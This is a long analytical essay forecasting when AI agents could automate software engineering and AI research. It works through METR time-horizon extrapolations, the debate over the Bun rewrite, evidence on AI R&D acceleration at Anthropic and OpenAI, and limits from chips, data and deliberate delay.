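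Junior engineers mostly carried out clear instructions, so this pattern supports the idea that AI is replacing execution first. But if people learn to make decisions by spending years writing code under supervision, companies that stop hiring juniors may later run short of people who can make those decisions.

In November, Kapoor and Narayanan set out a broader version of their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own trial, in which agents carried out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

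The November essay treats the obstacles as less permanent than the June title does. One of its examples is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from that observation and then ask whether drug testing could become faster too. A software company can ask the same question about its reviews, approvals and meetings, and it can change them much more easily than a government can change the rules for drug trials.

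### If agents take over the rest

Voss expects agents to take over nearly everything after somebody has decided what to build. Agents are already good at writing code, and Voss forecasts that they will move on to reviewing and maintaining it, then to releasing it and keeping it fast as the number of users grows. Voss lists three jobs as only "possibly safe" from automation: deciding what to build, defining what counts as good, and making software pleasant to use. The forecast assumes that nothing inherent in the jobs that come after writing code prevents their automation. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption for delivering software.

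The Bun project gives Voss's side some support. Agents reviewed the million new lines in detail, while Sumner read a good deal of the code and checked that the agents were finding real faults. Since the merge, a program has been feeding Bun unusual inputs around the clock. It sends any fault it finds to an agent, which reproduces the fault and proposes a repair. A person then reviews the repair, but no longer has to look for the fault.

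Two agents had reviewed every line where the 19 faults later appeared. Agents built on the same model may overlook the same things, so adding a third reviewer might not help much. But human reviewers miss faults too, and nobody knows how many a human translation of Bun would have introduced. To replace human review, agents need to be about as reliable as the people who do it now, at a lower cost. There is less evidence about agents running software for its users. Voss had not yet seen anyone use agents to remove the bottlenecks that appear as a system grows.

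Faster execution by agents could also make decisions easier. Sumner could test whether a rewrite was feasible in a week, so he did not have to decide in advance whether it was wise. In his view, a project like Bun could not realistically change its programming language until recently. If agents can now reverse such a choice in two weeks, a wrong first choice matters much less. This weakens the argument that architecture needs exceptional foresight, at least for programs with thorough tests. A poor choice about what data to store is harder to undo, because a rewrite cannot recover information that the company never collected.

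*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) gives an example of how costs can change software design. Shopify is building separate apps for Apple and Android phones to replace those built with React Native, a system that lets the two versions share much of their code. Companies used to share code largely because writing and maintaining everything twice was expensive. Some practices considered good architecture were ways to save programmers' time, and agents may not need them.

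A new company could go further and have agents build three versions of an ordering system, let the warehouse staff try each for a day, and keep the one they prefer. People would still decide, but none of them would have to be a software engineer. This seems to me the most serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, because even if people keep making the decisions, those people may not be engineers. But the staff can judge only what they see in a day. They would not notice that one version will fail during the Christmas rush, or that another exposes customers' addresses. Carlini, who used to test companies' security by trying to break into their systems, worries about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified.

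Another reason to keep engineers is that a supplier's AI model may become unavailable. According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the model Sumner had used was later unavailable for a time because of US export controls. A company with no engineers would have had to switch to another model or wait.

### What evidence would favour each side

We would learn little from more translations like Bun's, since both sides already accept that agents can do them, or from layoff announcements, since companies often use AI as an excuse. The number of engineering jobs could hold steady even if agents were able to do the work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's view about jobs and the earliest forecasts of the Automated Coder could both be right.

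Records of how engineers spend their time would be more informative. If agents keep improving but people still spend as many hours on decisions and review for each released change, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor. If those hours fall with no increase in outages or security faults, that would support Voss, and so would a fall in the employment of senior engineers at companies that are producing more software. So far Voss finds that the market for senior programmers is growing, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor.

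A company could test more directly whether design needs an engineer by running the same project twice, once with an experienced engineer giving 15 minutes of advice a day and once with no advice, and comparing the results. The project would need to be a new product with no earlier version to copy, and the comparison would have to include the cost of changing each program a year later. If the advice stopped making a difference on such projects, it would be hard to argue that design needs an engineer. If the advice still mattered while scores on verifiable tasks kept rising, the growing chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe would be a better guide than those scores to what agents can do alone.

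## Turning a trend into a date

The simplest way to get a date from these measurements is to assume that the time horizon will keep doubling at its recent pace, and to count the doublings that remain. If agents can complete 40-hour tasks today and a job requires a horizon of 160 hours, two more doublings are enough. The general formula is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

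The logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings, which doesn't have to be a whole number.

METR's measurements from November 2026 give a present horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) after 2.06 doublings, which would take about 7 months, until the middle of 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times the present horizon, or 5.6 doublings, so agents would reach it in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028.

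The date when AI could complete projects that take a person a working year depends heavily on the doubling time. If it is 2.1 months, the wait is about 12 months, and if it is 4.9 months, the wait is about 28, so the date could fall between late 2027 and the spring of 2029. Neither doubling time is far-fetched, given that METR's estimates at the start of 2026 ranged from 2.9 months for models released since 2024 to 6.5 months for all models since 2019.

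Kinniment and colleagues make a naive projection of 200 hours by July 2027. The formula gives almost the same date, because a fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, which would take a little over 8 months from late November. Both calculations assume that the trend will continue, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not that assumption.

METR's first projection gave much later dates. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* extended the trend since 2019 and projected a one-month horizon around mid-2029. The 80% range ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030 or mid-2031 (the paper gives both end dates). Extending the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025 instead put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. METR had little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven models, but so far it has predicted progress better than the trend since 2019.

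The past year allows a similar check. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Two months later, METR (2026) published doubling times for models since 2019, 2023 and 2024, which would have raised that horizon over twelve months to about 19, 37 and 91 hours respectively. The actual reading was about 40 hours, closest to the figure from the 2023 trend, although it comes from a different task suite. It was not obvious in advance which trend to use. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than about 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 was measured, Cotra was guessing over 100 hours.

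An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the present horizon, because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings remaining. Doubling the doubling time delays the date for a horizon of one working year by 20 months, compared with 3.6 months for halving the present horizon.

### How long a horizon is long enough?

The formula needs a required horizon, which METR's chart does not provide. In 2025, METR chose one month, partly because new employees often take about that long to learn their way around a company and begin to contribute. An AI with a one-month horizon might also be able to learn a company's systems and take on work that depends on knowing them.

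Daniel Kokotajlo originally required much more for the Automated Coder: a horizon of three years at 80% success. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that Kokotajlo had cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, which makes the date about six months earlier at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. Kokotajlo's median date became about a year and a half earlier in the same update, so most of the change probably came from other revisions, including the faster doubling time. Revising a guess after seeing a strong new model is reasonable, but another forecaster equally impressed by Opus 4.6 could have left the requirement at three years.

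The best argument for requiring only a short time horizon is that people rarely build a large program as one task. If agents could split a two-year project into month-long pieces and check each piece, a one-month horizon might be enough. The translation of Bun went roughly this way, and the agents did work that might have taken three engineers a year. But they had an existing structure to copy and a person supervising them. On a new product, somebody has to decide how to split the project, which is much of a software architect's job.

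A forecaster also has reason to require a time horizon longer than the project itself. Most work that takes a person months involves other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or with none. METR's suite has no tasks with repeated exchanges between an agent and a person, so it can't settle which meaning applies.

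A job may also depend on a skill at which agents are unusually weak. METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If an engineer's job requires such a skill, and the skill improves at the same pace as the others, the date for the whole job is 19 to 24 months later. Epoch AI gives the example of some simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, of which the best systems at the time completed only a little over 40%.

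A forecast can also start from agents' results on real work. OpenAI's internal figures implied a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, with a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, agents would reach a working year after 9.8 doublings, around the end of 2030, which is more than two years later than the date from METR's suite. This estimate relies on only two points in time. A year of work by an employee who knows the code is also a harder requirement than a year of work by a newcomer. Still, the result suggests that the summer of 2028 is early for ordinary engineering, even if METR's trend continues exactly.

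An agent with an infinite time horizon on METR's suite might still be unable to run a software project alone. It could complete self-contained tasks of any length and still be bad at finding out what a customer wants, because none of the tasks requires it. METR's Thomas Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for a forecast to depend on it so heavily, and he built METR's simpler forecasting model without it.

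### How reliable the agent has to be

The dates given so far from METR's suite all assume 50% success. In the 2025 paper, the models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate (every 204 days, compared with 207). Requiring 80% success therefore delays each date by a fixed 2 to 2.6 doublings, or 7 to 9 months at the current pace. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was closer to ten, which would make the delay about a year.

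Kokotajlo's revised requirement, a working year at 80% success, would then be met between about March and July 2029, instead of the summer of 2028. Kokotajlo's median in April was earlier, mid-2028, partly because the AI Futures Project's model allows the doubling time to shorten. On OpenAI's internal tasks, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October while the 50% horizon more than doubled. If that pattern continues on real work, the 50% and 80% trend lines are not parallel, and the extra wait for 80% success will keep growing.

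An 80% success rate can also refer either to a typical task of a given length or to a random task of that length. Suppose an agent completes a typical ten-hour task 80% of the time, an easier one 95% of the time and a harder one 30% of the time. Its success rate on a task picked at random from the three is only 68%. An employer handing over varied work needs reliability on random tasks. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that switching from typical to random tasks pushes the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% success back by 20 months, assuming exponential growth.

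Researchers disagree about the size of that delay. METR staff replied that their method is already closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis got much shorter ones. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Forecasts that depend on an 80% horizon therefore start from a less certain estimate than those that use a 50% horizon.

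Some work needs a success rate far above 80%. METR's note suggests that tasks may need a rate of 98% or more to be worth automating if reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. Moving money between accounts is probably one example. With a slope of 0.8, as for GPT-5, METR's formula makes the 98% horizon about 130 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could then be trusted only with such tasks up to about 18 minutes long, and every date would be about two years later.

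That is only a rough guide, because METR's curve is unreliable at success rates so close to 100%. Measuring 99% horizons properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's entire January suite contains.

Higher reliability doesn't save a proportional amount of human labour. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take people longer to fix. METR concludes that doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that companies can automate.

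### Exponential or superexponential?

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two can look almost identical in past data but give very different dates.

Suppose the horizon has grown from 1.25 hours to 40 over the past 18 months, which is five doublings. On an exponential curve, each doubling took 3.6 months. On a superexponential curve where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the first took 4.4 months and the fifth 2.9. The curves start and finish at the same points, and the horizons on them never differ by more than about a quarter in between. Individual METR readings have typically been uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so a handful would hardly be enough to distinguish the curves.

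After that the curves separate quickly. On the superexponential curve, the next doubling takes 2.6 months and the one after that 2.3, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. These infinitely many doublings add up to 2.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 26 months, at which point the horizon is infinite.

| Required horizon | Wait if every doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
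| One working month (167 hours) | 7 months | 5 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 12 months |
| Three working years | 26 months | 14 months |
| 125 working years | 45 months | 19 months |
| Any length at all | Never | 26 months |

The choice of curve therefore matters little to someone who thinks a month is enough, but a great deal to someone who requires decades. It also affects how much the other choices matter. Requiring three years instead of one delays the date by six months on the exponential curve, but by only two months on the other curve.

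The reanalysis found the same pattern in METR's actual data up to GPT-5.2. It fitted an exponential curve, two superexponential ones and one that levels off, and all four matched the past about equally well. The exponential curve reached a one-month horizon in September 2028, ten months after the faster superexponential one. For a horizon of 125 years, a possible requirement for the Automated Coder, the gap was 31 months (July 2032 and December 2029). The curve that levels off almost never reached a month. (These dates are later than those above partly because they start from older models, and apparently because they count a month as 730 hours instead of 167.)

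The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date stayed close to the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. METR staff objected that measurements go back to 2019, and that an exponential or slightly superexponential curve would probably fit the whole period best. With the older AI models included, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none followed a visible bend in the trend around 2024.

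The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four. That bend could reflect superexponential growth or a single step up to a faster, steady exponential pace, and the two would look much the same so far. AI that speeds up its own development could keep the curve bending upwards, and Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that such a speed-up has already begun at Anthropic.

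Growth in the time horizon must become superexponential at some point if an AI is ever able to do everything human experts can do with at least 80% success. Its success rate wouldn't fall below 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite. But we can't infer from this when growth would start to outpace an exponential. That could happen long before the Automated Coder or only shortly before AI that matches experts at everything.

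This uncertainty has a large effect on some forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's model, one setting determines how much harder or easier each doubling is than the previous one, and the data hardly constrain it. METR reports that changing this setting alone can move the model's predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Neither date is METR's own forecast.

The horizon's growth could also speed up or slow down while AI keeps improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, and they see no reason why the difficulty of tasks longer than those measured so far should follow a straight line. The horizon will jump from one month to three months almost at once if three-month projects are barely harder for an agent than one-month projects, but it will stall in between if they are much harder, for example because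 an early design mistake has time to cause damage.

### How far to trust the line

The best reason to trust the trend is how long it has held. GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and the best models now have one of about 40 hours, which is 16 doublings in under eight years. Reaching a horizon of a working year would take fewer than six more. METR wrote in mid-2026 that it had seen no evidence of growth slowing down, and the November measurements show none either. Growth will presumably level off some day, but small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, so a forecaster who expects a slowdown has to use other evidence to date it.

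The trend also doesn't seem to depend on using human time as the measure. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from the pattern of its successes and failures, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's chart.

METR's 2025 paper found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them just as fast. METR scored each of its longer tasks from 0 to 16 for messiness, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate in real time. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the cleaner and the messier half. If this holds for real work, messiness delays the dates without changing the slope of the trend. But even the messier tasks were fairly clean. The average task scored only 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

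The recent slope is less certain than the long-run trend because it depends on a small number of models and on the choice of tasks. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, twice as fast as on METR's own tasks for models from the same period. Also, the human times for most of the longest tasks are estimated, not measured. If people consistently overestimate how long such tasks take, the recent acceleration is overstated.

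Extrapolating far beyond the measurements is a bigger problem. A forecast that agents will reach tasks of a working month in mid-2027 requires only about two more doublings in task length, and METR should be able to check it fairly soon. A forecast for tasks of a working year will be very hard to check directly, because those tasks are 50 times as long as the ones agents now complete half the time. METR used 2,529 hours of human work to time more than 800 attempts for its entire 2025 paper, and timing one person on a single year-long task would take almost as many hours.

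## Whether progress will speed up or slow down

METR's trend implies that agents will reach a horizon of a working year in the summer of 2028, after 20 months of improvement at their present pace. At twice that pace they would get there in the autumn of 2027, and at half that pace in the spring of 2030. The main reason to expect a faster pace is that engineers at AI companies use coding agents to build better agents.

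### How agents could speed up their own improvement

Better agents write the code for experiments faster, so researchers can test more ideas in a month. Some of these ideas turn out to be what Anthropic has called compute multipliers, methods that get the same ability from less computing power. A method that needs half as many operations has the same effect as doubling the number of chips used for training. The next model is then more capable than it would otherwise have been, so its agents are more useful to researchers in the next round of research.

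Whether the cycle speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research 50% faster. If each generation also takes 30% more work than the last, it arrives in 87% (1.3 ÷ 1.5) of the time the last one took. If it takes 70% more work, it needs 113% of that time, so progress slows down even though AI's help with research keeps growing.

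Doubling engineers' speed doesn't double progress, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests occupy chips. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for the result. If the chips are already busy, extra experiments only lengthen the queue. To estimate the effect, Cotra uses a simple formula from economics (a Cobb-Douglas function) in which labour and computing power matter equally:

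rate of discovery = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With twice the labour and the same chips, researchers make 1.41 times as many discoveries. But progress also comes from companies training their models with more computing power each year. If discoveries provide two-thirds of progress and extra computing power the rest, the overall pace rises to ⅔ × 1.41 + ⅓, or about 1.28 times the old one. The gain is smaller if agents speed up only the coding rather than everything researchers do.

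By the same reasoning, doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve 2.5 times as fast if they provide two-thirds of progress, or three times as fast if they provide half. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, and squaring it gives a labour speed-up of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold. That means each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is more help than having ten times as many staff, who would get in one another's way.

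These figures depend heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally. Under Cotra's formula, labour would have to speed up 6.3 times for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast. If labour mattered more (an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5), it would have to speed up 3.7 times, and if it mattered less (0.3), 21 times.

### How much faster engineers work

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure directly how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers, randomly assigning whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025). Because the trial tested the tools of early 2025, it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it still shows that people's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be wrong.

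METR's follow-up of February 2026 estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. Apart from the people who stayed out of the study, METR (2026) gives another reason to treat this as a likely lower bound. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten hours of work, and AI makes six of them go 1.1 times as fast and the other four three times as fast. The overall speed-up is nearly 1.5 times, but if the developer holds back the four hours that AI helps with most, the trial measures only 1.1. METR adds in its progress report that many people now run several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer shows how much they get done. METR now calls this kind of trial unreliable.

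Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. *wunan's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic model card in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x. The average was 4x in the April 2026 survey and 12x in informal polls that October, in which staff voted with emoji on the company's chat system.

According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the April figure, read straightforwardly, would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

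There are reasons to distrust such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had cited in a February risk report, and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) later designed its own survey, which separates speed from value. For example, an engineer might use an agent to build a chart in an hour instead of two working days. That is a sixteenfold gain in speed, but the gain in value is small if nobody would have bothered to build the chart without AI.

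| Measurement | Factor | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | Describes old tools |
| Follow-up, published February 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 | Leaves out tasks and people that AI helps most |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4 | Self-reported |
| Anthropic code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | Counts lines, whatever they are worth |
| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | Self-reported, with emoji votes |

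The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. One of the company's internal tests is harder to dismiss, because a computer can measure the result. In this test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But this is an ideal task for an agent, since every attempt gets an immediate score.

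I would not average these numbers. The true speed-up for staff who use agents all day is probably well above 1.2, and the surveys are too weak to show whether it is closer to three or to ten.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring the pace of AI progress itself and asking what caused any change. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The assessment is the strongest evidence so far that progress has sped up and that AI is part of the reason.

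METR's work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

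Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reading METR's chart, dprkay (2026) puts the new rate at 29 points a year in *dprkay's Shortform*, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

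The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

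METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, this guess implies that AI has added about 0.8 times the earlier pace. If the pace is only 1.4 times what it was, which is the lower estimate, AI has added about 0.3 times the earlier pace.

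In the interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". So for now, most of AI's effect comes from people working with it.

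Readers can't check the central judgement, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers make faster progress. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

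I think the assessment still has some value despite these good reasons for caution. METR was free to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, it kept control of its conclusions, and it reached a less reassuring one than Anthropic had published. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

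The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the research feedback loop.) Cotra calls the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years and says that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But nobody has yet observed compounding, and a single change of pace in the data is consistent with either a loop that keeps getting faster or one that settles at twice the old speed.

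A forecaster who uses METR's time horizons could also mistakenly count the speed-up from AI's help twice. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months already includes much of this speed-up, because it comes from models that companies built with AI's help. The forecast would move earlier than the summer of 2028 only if progress sped up further.

### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different explanation for METR's result. It reports that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Reasoning models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and companies train them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because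 the agents of 2024 were not good enough. So perhaps each company's pace doubles once, when it learns to use reinforcement learning at large scale, and Anthropic got there later.

This would also explain why the factor is only 1.4 when METR includes other developers. If AI assistance were the main cause, OpenAI's scores should have started rising faster a second time, since its researchers also have good agents.

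Gains from giving reinforcement learning a larger share of training computation eventually run out. A company that uses 2% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can raise the share to 50% within a year or two, a 25-fold increase on top of any growth in the total. After that, the share can at most double, and reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's supply of chips. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that if the boost ended soon, it would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, which put growth at tenfold a year, forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

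*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 15 points a year, the 22-point difference is about a year and a half of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that the earlier acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. The acceleration appeared in three of its four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress on WeirdML did not speed up because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

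This is the best-supported reason to expect a slowdown, because it explains both the timing at the two companies and the lower figure across the industry. But METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on the computing power used in each area of training, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI. METR's time horizons also showed no slowdown as late as November 2026, although the forecast of a slower pace has another year to come true.

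dprkay suggests a mixed explanation, in which the new and larger Mythos models caused a jump in scores and progress after that ran at 1.63 times the old rate. The newest unreleased models make a jump alone less plausible, but METR's chart has too few points to rule out a jump followed by a milder acceleration.

### OpenAI's pretraining data

A second sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, which happens before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning cannot explain it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss for 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

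Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in seven months as it used to make in four years. Under standard scaling laws, gains should instead slow over time.

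gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that METR's analysis leaves out the obvious explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model with the code name Spud then appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in the chart, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In that case most of the bend is a backlog clearing, with ordinary human research behind it, and the line should flatten again once OpenAI has caught up.

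The capability indexes also give reason for caution, since they show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use long outputs, so that a better pretrained model does not gain as much on benchmarks. To me, gw's explanation seems more likely for most of the bend, and the next two or three OpenAI models should settle the matter. METR's Anthropic assessment is better evidence of acceleration than the loss data, even though the factor of seven is more striking.

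OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks a burst of new training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That depends on whether AI can do the part of research that people still do.

### Can AI do the research itself?

The feedback loop would be much stronger if AI could choose experiments well, because the company would then need fewer of them. In Cotra's formula, getting twice as much out of each chip would raise the rate of discovery by 41%, the same as having twice as many chips.

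METR found that AI cannot yet contribute much by itself to the most important parts of model training. This is the best direct evidence that AI cannot yet improve AI without people. However, the finding covers only one company, and the "signs of life" that staff described suggest that AI could soon make such contributions.

Agents have improved quickly at loosely specified work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures are Anthropic's own, and people still had to set the tasks. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year.

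That extrapolation assumes that agents will get better at choosing research directions as steadily as they have at the rest of the work. Brinsa points out that even after a clear experimental result, a researcher still has to decide which experiment to run next, which is the harder part. But much of AI research is searching for good options, such as the best settings for a training run, so agents could speed up progress a good deal while people still supply the new methods.

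### Chips, money and data

Companies cannot keep increasing their computing power at the recent rate for very long. For now, the revenue that pays for chips is growing faster than before. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in the first part of 2026. But a company with $50 billion in sales that tripled them every year would pass $1.3 trillion after three years, so growth has to slow at some point. Data centres and power stations also take years to build, even for companies that can afford them.

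How much this matters depends on where progress comes from. METR found that training computation does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which suggests that better methods do. A member of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently rather than having more of it.

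The larger the share of progress that comes from better methods, the less a shortage of chips for the largest training runs would slow progress. Doubling the pace would also take less help from AI. If methods provide 90% of progress, they would have to improve 2.1 times as fast to double the overall pace. Under Cotra's formula, that requires labour to speed up by a factor of about 4.5.

Researchers still need computing power to find better methods. In Cotra's account, growth in staff and chips has kept progress steady while ideas got harder to find. If the supply of chips levelled off, AI's contribution would have to grow even faster to make up for it. A chip shortage would therefore probably slow the discovery of new methods first and affect the models themselves only later. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although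 Anthropic redacted the details.

Data for work that is hard to check could run short sooner, because records of how well a design held up take years to collect. The WeirdML result is weak evidence of what happens in areas that training has not focused on. METR's factor of two also applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is no evidence that agents are getting better any faster at judging how large systems should be structured.

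This shortage would slow progress toward an AI that could replace a software architect more than it would slow the feedback loop. Much of AI research is easy to score by checking whether a new method lowers the loss. Agents might therefore speed up AI research for years while remaining mediocre at deciding what a retailer's ordering system should do. The loop would help with that problem only if it produced a method that learns from far fewer examples.

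### Deliberate delay

AI companies can also choose to go more slowly. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

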